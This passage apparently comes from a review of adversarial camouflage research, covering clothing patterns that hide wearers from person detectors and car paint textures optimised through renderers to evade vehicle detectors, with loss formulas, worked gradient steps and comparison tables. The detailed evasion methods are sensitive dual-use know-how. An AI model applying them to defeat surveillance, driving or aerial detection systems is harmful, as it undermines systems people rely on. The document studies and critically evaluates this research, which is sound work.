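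To get images for the detector, the team dressed a 3D human model in a T-shirt and trousers and drew it with a differentiable renderer, software that draws a 3D object and can compute how each pixel changes with the object's surface colours. They placed the figure on background photographs and varied the light, position, size and viewing angle, choosing more often the angles from which the detector still found the person. They predicted the printed colours from a photographed chart, as Xu and colleagues had done.

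Simulating loose cloth was harder. A tailor's flat pattern separates the front, back and sleeves, although their edges meet on the finished shirt. Shifting the colours slightly on this pattern can move some from the back onto a sleeve. The team therefore made a second flat layout with the seams joined, shifted the colours there and transferred the result back to the original pieces. They also distorted the shape of the 3D model.

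To test the cloth simulation, they made three outfits, each a T-shirt and trousers, and filmed them with Faster R-CNN as the detector, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Three actors turned in a circle 3 m from the camera, indoors and outdoors, again giving 192 frames per outfit. Random camouflage had an ASR of 0%, AdvCaT optimised without the simulation reached 19.27%, and AdvCaT optimised with it reached 85.94%. Since all three outfits were camouflage, the simulation is the most likely reason for the difference between the two AdvCaT results. The actors were all between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the trial doesn't show how well the pattern works on other builds.

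### When the detector boxes only part of the wearer

Hu, Chu and colleagues also measured how much the success rate depends on the IoU threshold, since the usual 0.5 ignores badly fitting boxes on the wearer. In a digital test on Faster R-CNN, they scored the same patterns at four thresholds. For this comparison, they tiled the 2019 patch over the whole outfit.

| Pattern | ASR at IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
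|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |
| 2019 patch, repeated | 69.33% | 72.27% | 75.80% | 85.97% |
| AdvTexture | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| AdvCaT | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |

At an overlap (IoU) threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture and AdvCaT appear equally effective. At 0.1, AdvTexture succeeds in about a fifth of the images, so in most of the others Faster R-CNN still put a person box on or around the wearer. The AdvCaT team used 0.1 for their other tests, including the filmed one. The AdvTexture trial used 0.5, so its 93.0% success rate against Faster R-CNN may include many frames with a badly fitting box on the wearer.

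A digital test in *VFACamou*, with rendered people in varied poses, supports this. On Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture's ASR was 12.08% at an IoU requirement of 0.1 and 62.20% at 0.5. On YOLOv8, a detector from 2023, its ASR was about 27% at both, so the effect of the IoU requirement depends on the detector as well as the pattern.

### AdvTiles: choosing and arranging tiles

A control point in AdvCaT affects the whole region around it, which makes it hard to refine small details separately. *AdvTiles*, published in August 2026, describes a camouflage pattern assembled from 76 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide. Every tile has adjustable settings for the position of its colour regions, the sharpness of their boundaries, the complexity of their outlines and the area each colour fills. The software treats the cloth as a grid and, for each cell, keeps a score for every tile. The optimisation changes the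 tile settings and the scores together.

Choosing one tile for a cell is all-or-nothing, so the team also used a form of Gumbel-softmax. The software draws the cloth with the single chosen tile, but calculates its corrections as if it had blended all the tiles in proportion to their probabilities. During optimisation, the blend moves closer to a single tile.

The loss is a weighted sum:

L = D + 0.5E + 0.5U + 0.3C

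D is the same detection loss as in AdvCaT. E is high when the edges of neighbouring tiles do not match, and C is the average difference in colour across the joins. U discourages the repeated use of a few tiles. It is 0 when all 76 tiles are equally common, 0.84 when two tiles each cover half the cloth, and 1 when a single tile covers all of it.

The team rendered the clothes with 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents a person as a cloud of small, soft-edged ellipsoids instead of a mesh of triangles. They varied the camera position, distance and lighting and used 912 street photographs as backgrounds, each altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night. That made 3,648 images, and they kept 1,216 of them for testing. They held the shape of the body and clothes fixed, whereas AdvCaT simulated deformation and had a filmed success rate of only 19.27% without it. The AdvTiles team expected small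 tiles to keep working when cloth folds or something partly covers it, but only a test of worn clothing can confirm that.

The team made AdvTiles clothes and compared them indoors and outdoors with AdvCaT clothing and ordinary camouflage. The main text gives the numerical results only in a chart of attack success rate (ASR) by viewing angle. AdvTiles had an ASR above 90% at most angles, AdvCaT's ASR varied widely, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The text does not state how many people wore the clothes or how many frames the chart represents, so the results could come from one short video or many. These numbers may be in the supplement, which the team cites for further physical tests.

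### How much of the gain comes from coverage

*AdvTiles* gives the fullest comparison of these methods, in a digital test on YOLOv5. It tests five older patterns in their original form and then with each one repeated across the whole garment. NatPatch (2021) is a patch designed to resemble an ordinary picture, and T-SEA (2023) and AdvReal (2026) are newer patches. The three camouflage patterns cover the whole garment by design.

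| Pattern | ASR in original form | ASR covering the whole garment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8% |
| AdvCaT | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5% |

In its original form, the 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage. Repeating it added 49.5 percentage points, and repeating AdvTexture added 57.8, raising its result from 39.1% to 96.9%. Hu, Huang and colleagues designed AdvTexture to repeat across a garment, so 96.9% is the fairer figure to compare with the 97.5% for AdvTiles. The gap between them is smaller than the reported spread of the AdvTexture result, which is 1.3 points either way. The gap between AdvTiles and AdvReal, at 97.2%, is also smaller than AdvReal's spread of 0.7 points. On this detector, these results are no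 evidence that AdvTiles hides people better than the best older patterns do once they cover the same area.

Full coverage only helps if the pattern is effective. Random camouflage also covers the whole garment, but it scored 12.8%. The method matters too, since optimised patterns with full coverage scored from 62.1% to 97.5%. AdvTiles beat AdvCaT, the other optimised camouflage, by 23.9 points, although both cover the whole garment.

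Some of those 23.9 points may come from the test setup. The test images used the same rendering method and kinds of background as the images used to optimise AdvTiles. The team does not state in the main text whether they optimised the older patterns again for YOLOv5. If they reused published patterns made for other detectors, the table compares a white-box attack with transferred ones.

It also gives no IoU requirement, which matters because the precision and recall suggest that YOLOv5 still drew quite a few boxes. For AdvTiles, recall was 2.5% and precision 24.8%. If each of the 1,216 test images contained one person, YOLOv5 found about 30 of them and drew about 92 boxes that counted as wrong. The same calculation gives about 24 wrong boxes for random camouflage and 22 for the repeated AdvTexture. These are rough estimates, because the precision for AdvTiles varied by almost 11 points between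 runs. Some of the wrong boxes could be badly fitting ones on the wearer, like those Faster R-CNN drew around people in AdvTexture. A score at an IoU requirement of 0.1 would help to show whether they were.

Repeating a pattern helped less on filmed clothes. For their trial with YOLOv2, Hu, Huang and colleagues also made shirts with the 2019 patch and with the pattern from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, printing each pattern once on one shirt and repeatedly on another. The single patterns worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. The repeated versions had some effect from other angles, but their mean ASR stayed below 50% at almost every angle. The detector's AP was 0.996 for the repeated 2019 patch and 0.359 for AdvTexture. In that trial, optimising the pattern for repetition made far more difference than repetition alone.

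### What a natural look costs

A pattern that hides its wearer from a detector may draw attention from people nearby. Someone looking for a detector's weaknesses can use the strongest pattern available anyway, but someone studying a realistic threat may want clothes that look ordinary.

NatPatch tries to make a patch look ordinary by restricting it to pictures that an image-generating network can produce, such as a dog. *DAP* (2024), a paper on another clothing patch, reports that NatPatch's published code sometimes failed to converge on a realistic picture when rerun. The approach also suits a whole garment poorly because, as Hu, Chu and colleagues point out, a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but strange when repeated all over it.

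The AdvCaT researchers showed 93 volunteers pictures of eight T-shirts, identical except for the pattern, and asked them to score each from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"). The AdvCaT shirt averaged 4.89, significantly higher than the five other adversarial patterns and close to the lower-scoring of the two ordinary patterns, which averaged 5.05 and 6.08. The volunteers rated pictures on a screen, so the survey didn't test whether people would notice the shirt in a crowd.

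*VFACamou* used a computed measure instead. Its loss includes a term that pulls the texture towards military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow, and another that controls how much the pattern varies from place to place. Adding these terms raised a colour similarity score from 64.22% to 75.32%. Such a score is easy to calculate and repeat, but a garment can have the right colours and still look odd.

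AdvCaT gives the clearest example of how keeping a pattern close to ordinary camouflage lowers its attack success rate (ASR). Its parameter λ controls how far the optimisation may depart from ordinary camouflage. Raising λ increased the ASR, but at the maximum of 1 the pattern looked strange, so the team settled on 0.7. Their choice of colours mattered much less. Every combination they tried had an ASR above 97% against Faster R-CNN in the digital test.

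The methods rank differently in different tests. In the AdvCaT team's digital test on Faster R-CNN, with an IoU requirement of 0.1, the repeated NatPatch had an attack success rate of 43.66%, against 72.27% for the repeated 2019 patch. In the AdvTiles test on YOLOv5, NatPatch was 4.6 points ahead of the 2019 patch. AdvCaT did better than AdvTexture in the first test and worse in the second.

The AdvTiles team calls its pattern natural-looking, but the main text includes no observer ratings or computed measure of naturalness, so the 97.5% success rate doesn't establish that a pattern can look like camouflage without becoming less effective. The loss keeps neighbouring tiles continuous but doesn't compare the result with real camouflage. A rating study like the one for AdvCaT, with both patterns on the same garment, would show whether AdvTiles achieved its higher success rate without looking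 less natural than AdvCaT.

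## Optimising a vehicle's paintwork through a renderer

A car body is rigid, so researchers don't need to simulate the folds that made clothing difficult. Given the car's shape and the camera's position, software can calculate where each point of the paint will appear in the image. However, cameras capture cars from every side and from above, so a patch on one side is not enough, as with clothing. Repainting a real car for every version of a pattern would also be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore optimise the paint on a 3D model and physically produce only the finished pattern.

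Most of the images come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. It supplies cars, streets, weather and the exact camera position. The detectors, however, were trained on real photographs from the COCO dataset.

### What the optimisation maximises

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, optimised a full-coverage texture for a car, leaving out only the glass, tyres and lights. An earlier method from the same year, DAS, had covered just the roof, bonnet and doors. The FCA team looked for the texture T that maximises

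J( F( Φ( R(M, T; θ) ) ), Y )

In the formula, M is the mesh, which describes the car's shape as a net of small triangles. R is a differentiable renderer that draws the mesh with texture T as seen from camera position θ. Φ places the drawn car in a street scene, F is the detector applied to that scene, and J measures how far the detector's output is from the correct answer, Y.

In practice, the team made J large by making this sum small:

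L = 0.05A + B + 0.5C + V

A is the overlap (IoU) between the detector's box and the true box, B is the objectness score, C is the probability of the class "car", and V is a smoothness term like those used for clothing.

For the placement step, the software starts with a CARLA image of the same car in a street. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the car, and the software replaces them with the newly drawn car:

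final image = m × drawn car + (1 − m) × street image

The mask m is 1 on the car and 0 everywhere else. DAS had instead added the pixel values of the two pictures, which Wang and colleagues say made it hard for the optimisation to converge.

### One gradient, from the score to the door

Suppose a point on the car door has a surface value of 0.8, on a grey scale from 0 to 1, and lies in shade that halves the light. The pixel that shows it has a value of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Suppose also that raising this pixel by 0.01 would raise the detector's score by 0.002, which makes the gradient at the pixel 0.2. Raising the surface value by 0.01 raises the pixel by only 0.005 and the score by 0.001, so the gradient at the surface is half as large:

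0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The optimisation lowers the surface value because darkening the point lowers the score. With a step size of 0.1, the surface value falls by 0.1 × 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.79, and the pixel falls from 0.4 to 0.395. Road pixels have a mask value of 0, so they don't affect the paint, and neither do parts of the car that face away from the camera. The software repeats the calculation over thousands of images and camera positions, which makes this a form of EoT.

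A renderer that leaves out the shade would use a factor of 1 instead of 0.5. This would double the gradient and, more seriously, draw the pixel at 0.8, a value the camera would never record there. It would also exaggerate the pattern's contrast. Next to a dark stripe with a surface value of 0.2, the point at 0.8 stands out by 0.6 in the rendered image but by only 0.3 in the shade. A pattern that depends on the stronger contrast may fail on a car parked under a tree.

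### Getting gradients when the simulator has none

The CARLA simulator renders convincing light and shadow, but it cannot calculate how a pixel changes with the paint. CAMOU (2019) therefore trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, predicting the detector's score for a car with a given pattern. It used gradients calculated through that network to optimise the pattern, then repeated the finished pattern over the car.

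Because the stand-in never renders the car, its predictions can differ from the detector's output on a properly rendered image, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. The optimisation may then exploit the stand-in's mistakes. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) instead searched for a pattern with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, but such a search struggles to find a good pattern among so many possible colourings.

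FCA used Neural Renderer, a 2018 program that draws a mesh and approximates the missing gradients. Wang and colleagues optimised its texture against YOLOv3 on 12,500 CARLA images and tested it on 3,000 others. They reported P@0.5, which they define as the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Their main comparison used four detectors other than YOLOv3, so the table shows how the attack transferred to detectors it was not optimised against. One of the four, SSD, is an older detector that works in a single pass.

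| Paint | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.07% | 86.04% | 81.54% | 89.24% |
| CAMOU | 74.01% | 69.64% | 73.81% | 76.44% |
| DAS, part of the body | 72.58% | 62.11% | 68.81% | 70.21% |
| DAS, whole body | 60.52% | 51.43% | 49.93% | 52.07% |
| FCA | 32.07% | 34.00% | 28.67% | 30.80% |

All these rows use the same test images and detectors. Wang and colleagues took the figures for CAMOU and partial DAS from the DAS paper and made the whole-body version of DAS themselves. Extending DAS to the whole body lowered the scores by 11 to 19 points, and FCA lowered them by another 17 to 28. Wang and colleagues credit their loss function for this further reduction. The table has no car painted in random colours, so it doesn't show how far any unusual all-over paint would have lowered the scores.

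The team also tried parts of the loss separately. The ASR on YOLOv5 was 46.16% with objectness alone, 82.83% with class probability alone and 87.67% with the full loss. Objectness had been the best target for the cardboard patch of 2019. The results may differ because Thys and colleagues tested their patch on the detector they had optimised it for, while these figures measure transfer to another detector.

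To study the effects of distance and angle, Wang and colleagues ran YOLOv5 on 4,320 pictures of the car against a plain background. The attack success rate ranged from 68.6% to 100%, depending on the distance and the side of the car. They made these pictures with Neural Renderer, which they had also used during optimisation, so the test shows that the pattern works from many positions but does not show whether it works under different lighting.

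### Keeping the light of the scene

Neural Renderer lights the car with its own light source, so a car in a foggy or dark street looks pasted in from another picture. DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023) replaced Neural Renderer with learned renderers, which are networks that take an image of the car in its surroundings and redraw the car with a new pattern while keeping features such as shadows.

Both methods optimise a square pattern and project copies of it onto the car. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) found that the learned renderers did not place the pattern exactly where Unreal Engine placed it in the test. ACTIVE used depth images to place it more accurately, but the textures still differed visibly. If a dark blotch sits on the door handle during optimisation but on the window frame in the test, the detector receives a different pattern from the one that was optimised.

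RAUCA divides the work. Neural Renderer puts the texture in the right place, and a second network adds the light and weather. That network looks at a CARLA image of the same car in white, from the same position, and produces two values for each pixel, a and b:

final pixel = a × drawn pixel + b

In fog, a might be 0.3 and b 0.5, which would turn surface values of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.74 and 0.56. The contrast shrinks from 0.6 to 0.18, and the gradient shrinks to 0.3 of its former size. The optimisation has to find a pattern that still works after the fog has removed most of its contrast.

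Zhou and colleagues trained the second network on CARLA images of the car in various colours. They weighted its errors by the area of the image divided by the area of the car. If a car fills a tenth of the image, its errors count ten times as much, which keeps distant cars from having too little influence on the training. They then optimised the texture on 40,960 images covering 16 weather conditions, which combined four sun heights with four fog densities.

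Their detection loss also differs from FCA's:

L = −log(1 − H), where H is the highest value of IoU × class score × objectness

A box with an IoU of 0.8, a class score of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95 has an H of 0.684 and a loss of 1.15. If the pattern brings H down to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. This loss covers every box that overlaps the car, including off-centre ones, whereas FCA uses only the prediction responsible for the centre of the car.

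The team tested each texture on 7,593 images of a CARLA model of the Audi E-Tron. The scores are average precision (AP), from 0 to 1, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The team had optimised RAUCA on YOLOv3, so the Faster R-CNN column shows how well it transfers to another detector.

| Paint | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.700 | 0.761 |
| Random colours | 0.623 | 0.652 |
| DAS | 0.638 | 0.710 |
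| FCA | 0.555 | 0.654 |
| DTA | 0.507 | 0.534 |
| ACTIVE | 0.439 | 0.496 |
| RAUCA | 0.304 | 0.406 |

This table is more informative than FCA's because it includes a car painted in random colours. Against Faster R-CNN, the FCA texture did no better than random paint. DAS, which covers less of the car, did worse than random paint on both detectors.

RAUCA had an advantage, because the test used the same 16 kinds of weather as its optimisation. In a second test with 16 new kinds, AP on YOLOv3 was 0.369 for RAUCA and 0.594 for ACTIVE, so the lead did not depend on having seen the exact conditions. The other methods had still never been optimised for varied weather, which leaves open whether RAUCA won because of its renderer or its images. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by making four textures and testing them on YOLOv3:

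| Images used for optimisation | AP with Neural Renderer | AP with light and weather added |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The better renderer improved the attack even with a single kind of weather. Varied weather helped only when the renderer could show its effects on the car. With plain Neural Renderer, it slightly weakened the attack. The team's plausible explanation is that the fog appeared in the street but not on the car, which made the pictures less realistic and misdirected the optimisation.

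*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* describes a method that varies the light, material and viewpoint inside the renderer, so a change in light affects the bonnet and the door differently. Many methods instead imitate changing conditions by altering the finished picture, such as by brightening or darkening it, which treats the car as a flat object.

### Putting the texture where the paint will be

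A manufacturer needs a flat layout of the car's surface, called a UV map, to paint or print a texture. FCA stores a separate set of colours for each triangle of the mesh and converts them to a UV map only after the optimisation. The conversion distorts the pattern, and the optimisation can't correct for that.

In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the RAUCA team (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) extended its method so that gradients reach the flat map directly. The team also found that Neural Renderer can leave some points on the map without a gradient. For each triangle, the renderer reads the map at a fixed number of places and blends the four nearest points at each. If a triangle covers 1,000 points and the renderer reads it at 64 places, at most 256 points receive a gradient, and the rest keep their random starting colours. The new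 version instead assigns every point on the map to the nearest places on the triangle.

The extended paper compares three renderers by average AP over six detectors. AP was 0.201 with Neural Renderer alone, 0.091 with light and weather added, and 0.082 when gradients also reached the whole map. In this simulation, the lighting mattered much more than the gaps in the map. Average AP also depended on the images used to make the texture. With the final renderer, it was 0.233 for images with one kind of weather, 0.17 for the original 16 kinds and 0.082 for an improved set. The improved set had more useful sun heights, more varied camera positions and a surface that looked like a sticker instead of car paint.

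Smoothing the pattern also helped the attack, as average AP rose from 0.082 to 0.160 without the smoothness term. In FCA the same kind of term had slightly reduced the attack's success, so its value depends on the rest of the method. FCA applied the term to the rendered image, while the extended RAUCA applied it to the flat map, which may explain the difference.

A flat map can also distort the pattern, because a curved surface can't lie flat without stretching somewhere. If a panel is 10 cm wide on the car but 5 cm wide on the map, the pattern comes out twice as wide as planned. Liu and colleagues reduced this by adjusting the map in Maya, a 3D modelling program that shows stretched and compressed areas in colour. They worked outwards from the centre of each surface, moving the surrounding points until little distortion was left.

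### Two renderers in one picture

Liu and colleagues also combined two kinds of renderer. A physically based renderer imitates how light reflects in the real world but cannot provide gradients, while a differentiable renderer provides gradients but simplifies the lighting. The team used CARLA, which is physically based, for the street and the unpainted parts of the car, and PyTorch3D, which is differentiable, for the parts that carry the pattern.

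To join the pictures, the software must identify which pixels show the pattern. It draws the car again in two shades of grey, one for the patterned parts and one for the rest. It uses only dim, even light, because strong light would create reflections that make the two greys overlap. A brightness cut-off then separates the two.

This method makes the picture around the pattern more realistic, but the pattern still comes from the simpler renderer. Random changes in brightness and contrast imitate different lighting, but they affect the whole patterned area rather than following the shape of the car. The team measured the separate benefits of the second renderer and the adjusted map only on a physical model car, so the simulated results show only how well the whole method works.

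For those results, the team placed a Chevrolet Impala in 80 locations across eight CARLA cities. They used 6,336 images from 72 locations to optimise the texture and 704 images from the other eight to test it. They left out views from more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, where the detector often missed the unaltered car and, from the top, classified it as a mobile phone.

They also remade several older textures for the same car, including CAC (2022), which, like the new method, optimises a flat map. In the table, P@0.5 is the precision for the class "car", and an asterisk marks a white-box attack.

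| Paint | ASR, Faster R-CNN | P@0.5, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 | P@0.5, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 87.4% | – | 83.9% |
| Random colours | 28.0% | 75.4% | 28.5% | 75.7% |
| FCA, same parts as the new method | 41.0% | 72.6% | 37.0%* | 77.9%* |
| FCA, whole car | 43.8% | 73.0% | 51.8%* | 68.2%* |
| CAC, whole car | 79.1%* | 34.1%* | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Two renderers | 89.8%* | 9.1%* | 83.1% | 28.0% |

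Random colours counted as a success in more than a quarter of the images, so the 37.0% for FCA on its own target detector is a weak result. The team blames the way some older methods store colours, with the same number of pixels in every triangle, so that a large panel carries no more detail than a tiny one. The results for CAC fit this explanation. On YOLOv3, CAC did much better than the whole-car version of FCA, even though CAC was designed for Faster R-CNN and FCA for YOLOv3. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and a remade texture may be weaker than the original.

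### Building the car from photographs

Meshes and simulators both need somebody to model the car. 3D Gaussian Splatting, a technique based on ellipsoids, can instead reconstruct the car from photographs. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGA, the first method to use the technique for vehicle camouflage. AdvTiles later applied it to clothes.

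The first version did not produce a single texture that someone could print. Ordinary Gaussian Splatting reproduces highlights by letting an ellipsoid's colour vary with the direction of view. The optimisation could therefore make the same spot on the door light from the left and dark from the right, which ordinary paint can't do.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, fixed this by modelling the paint separately from the lighting. Each ellipsoid has a base colour, called albedo, that is the same from every direction, and values for roughness, metallic shine and the direction it faces. The software calculates the visible colour from these values and a chosen light, and the optimisation changes only the albedo. Reconstructing the whole street in this way failed because the photographs showed its outer parts from too few angles, so the team reconstructed only the car and used an image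 translation model to adapt the background to each new light.

An attack can also edit a photograph directly, without a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) does this to produce patterns that blend in with the surroundings. It uses the lightness of the original image as a rough substitute for shading and, according to its conclusion, does not model the car's shape, material or other viewpoints. A convincing edited photograph therefore doesn't show that one coat of paint would work from every side.

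### When different views disagree

Averaging over views causes problems with any renderer. If darkening a point on the front wing lowers the detection score when the camera is ahead of the car but raises it equally when the camera is at the side, the two gradients cancel and the point stays the same. Distance also matters, because a car 20 m away covers about a sixteenth of the image area it covers at 5 m, so far fewer points on its surface receive a gradient.

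*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), or GCAC, deals with both problems. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, give conflicting gradients different weights. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports another shortcut, in which the optimisation concentrates the effective part of the pattern at the front and rear of the car, while the large side panels have little effect. Its method repeatedly hides parts of the pattern so the rest has to work without them.

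R-PGA spends more time on the difficult conditions. Lou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of angle, distance and light into groups and kept a difficulty score for each. All scores start high, for example at 10. Each time the software draws an image from a group, the new score is half the old one plus half the current loss. A loss of 0.4 would lower a score of 10 to 5.2. The chance of choosing a group then rises with its score:

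chance of group i = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(s) over all groups)

If there were only two groups, with scores of 2 and 1, the software would choose the harder one 73% of the time. In the team's simulation, average AP over six detectors was 0.068 with the full method and 0.097 without this step. Leaving out the adapted backgrounds instead raised AP to 0.107, and leaving out the separation of paint and light raised it to 0.126.

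For their main comparison, Lou and colleagues tested each texture on 4,320 CARLA images covering six kinds of weather, four distances and camera angles from level to directly overhead. They optimised R-PGA on YOLOv3. PVT is a transformer-based model.

| Paint | AP, YOLOv3 | AP, Faster R-CNN | AP, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.731 |
| FCA | 0.498 | 0.351 | 0.688 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.146 | 0.416 |
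| RAUCA, extended version | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.404 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.338 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.252 |

Some of these images are hard for a detector even without the attack, as YOLOv3 reached an AP of only 0.525 on an ordinary car. Half of the camera angles are above 45 degrees, the range that Liu and colleagues had excluded. The attack still had a large effect, but part of the low final score comes from views in which the detector would have done poorly anyway. R-PGA was much less effective against two larger models, lowering AP from 0.899 to 0.742 on DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 on GLIP.

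R-PGA can work from photographs of a real car, but for this test the team reconstructed the car from CARLA images to make the comparison with older methods fair. They also used CARLA to train the model that adapts the backgrounds. The table is therefore good evidence for the optimisation method and the separation of paint and light, but it provides little evidence about the advantage of using real photographs.

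### The same texture on different test sets

Figures from different papers don't form a ranking, even when the method and the detector have the same names. FCA and Faster R-CNN appear together in five simulated tests:

| Test | Images | Measure | Ordinary paint | Random colours | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3,000 | P@0.5 | 86.0% | – | 34.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, RAUCA | 7,593 | AP | 0.761 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
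| Zhou and colleagues, extended paper, new weather | 7,593 | AP | 0.774 | 0.562 | 0.453 |
| Liu and colleagues, whole car | 704 | P@0.5 | 87.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| Lou and colleagues, R-PGA | 4,320 | AP | 0.571 | – | 0.351 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. In FCA's own test, its texture removed more than half of the correct detections, but in two of the other tests it did about as well as random colours. The tests used different measures, which explains some of this, and Liu and colleagues had to remake the texture for another car. Still, a texture that worked reliably on Faster R-CNN should have clearly beaten random paint in all three tests that included it.

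The results for ACTIVE show how much the simulator's settings alone can change a texture's measured effect. Zhou and colleagues tested its published texture on YOLOv3 in both of their papers, in weather they had not used for optimisation. AP was 0.594 in the first paper and 0.176 in the second. For an ordinary car, it fell from 0.814 to 0.591, so the second test was harder for the detector even without camouflage, but the drop for ACTIVE was almost twice as large. The texture and the detector were the same in both papers, but the team had changed the sun heights, camera positions and surface material in the CARLA images used for optimisation, and probably in the test images as well.

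## Testing vehicle camouflage on scale models, on real cars and from the air

To save money, researchers usually test full-coverage textures by printing the pattern, sticking it on a model car and photographing it. The physical trials of FCA, RAUCA and the two-renderer method all worked this way, and both RAUCA trials also included ACTIVE's published pattern. Du, Chen and colleagues used real cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They placed printed patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them, and filmed from a tall building and a drone.

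| | FCA | RAUCA | RAUCA, extended | Two renderers | Aerial trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object filmed | Toy car with printed paper | Model cars with printed stickers | Model cars with printed stickers | 3D-printed model with printed textures | Real cars with printed paper |
| Scale | Not stated | 1:12 | 1:12 | 1:20 | Full size |
| Vehicles | Number not stated | 6 | 7 | Number not stated | 3 |
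| Locations | 3 surroundings | 2 outdoors, 1 desktop set with smoke | 3 | Not stated | 2 |
| Viewpoints | 8 directions, 3 distances (not measured) | 8 directions, 3 camera angles, 3 distances | 8 or 24 directions, 4 camera angles, 2 distances | Full turn, 2 camera angles | From 40 m and 60 m up |
| Images | 144 per finish | 552 per finish | 576 per finish | Apparently 88 per finish | 5,783 frames with a pattern, 1,568 without |
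| Detectors | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Control | Ordinary finish | Unpainted model | Unpainted model | Original finish, random pattern | Same cars without a pattern |
| Result | Correct detections by Faster R-CNN fell from 88.9% to 24.3% | AP on YOLOv3 fell from 0.770 to 0.195 | Average AP fell from 0.924 to 0.448 | Frames in which Faster R-CNN found the car fell from 81.8% to 9.1% | Average score fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level |

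### The toy car

Citing limited funds, Wang and colleagues printed the FCA texture on an office laser printer, cut out the pieces and stuck them on a toy car. They took 144 photographs of the car with a phone, from eight directions and three distances in three surroundings, presumably two for each combination. The table shows the percentage of correct detections.

| Finish | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
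|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 96.5% |
| CAMOU | 72.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, part of the body | 100% | 65.3% | 52.1% | 68.1% |
| DAS, whole body | 94.4% | 43.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| FCA | 65.3% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 29.2% |

FCA reduced detection the most on all four detectors, none of which the team had used to optimise it. YOLOv5 still found the toy car in about two thirds of the photographs, twice its rate of 32.1% in the simulation. Faster R-CNN found it less often in the photographs (24.3%) than in the simulation (34.0%). Some detectors may react strongly to any unusual paint, since the whole-body version of DAS barely affected YOLOv5 but halved the detections by Faster R-CNN. The trial had no randomly coloured car to test this.

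### The 1:12 models

For the first RAUCA trial, Zhou and colleagues covered five scale models of the Audi E-Tron with different camouflage patterns and left a sixth unpainted. They photographed each model on an asphalt road and in an open square, at noon, in the afternoon and at night, taking 432 pictures per car. For fog, they put the models on an imitation road on a desktop and used a smoke machine. Because the smoke kept changing, they took five pictures in a row from each position, which added 120 pictures per car.

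RAUCA had the lowest AP at night, 0.137 compared with 0.242 for ACTIVE. At noon the two patterns were level (0.252 and 0.253), and in smoke ACTIVE did slightly better (0.163 against 0.200). The team attributes the smoke result to the smoke's uneven density. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the smoke results can't be used to rank the two patterns.

The extended trial covered three locations in sunlight, shadow and darkness, but not in fog. Zhou and colleagues describe the camera positions as "eight azimuths per 15°", which could mean eight directions or one every 15 degrees. Both readings fit the total of 576 pictures per car. The new version of RAUCA had an average AP of 0.448 over six detectors, ranging from 0.298 on YOLOv3 to 0.582 on Sparse R-CNN, a two-stage detector. ACTIVE's average was 0.497, so RAUCA's lead was much smaller than in the simulation, where RAUCA averaged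 0.082 and ACTIVE 0.220.

The two trials used the same kind of model, the same phone model and several of the same patterns, so their results on YOLOv3 give a rough idea of how repeatable such a trial is:

| Finish | AP, first trial | AP, extended trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.770 | 0.863 |
| DAS | 0.756 | 0.869 |
| FCA | 0.493 | 0.619 |
| DTA | 0.339 | 0.591 |
| ACTIVE | 0.231 | 0.427 |
| RAUCA, first version | 0.195 | 0.349 |

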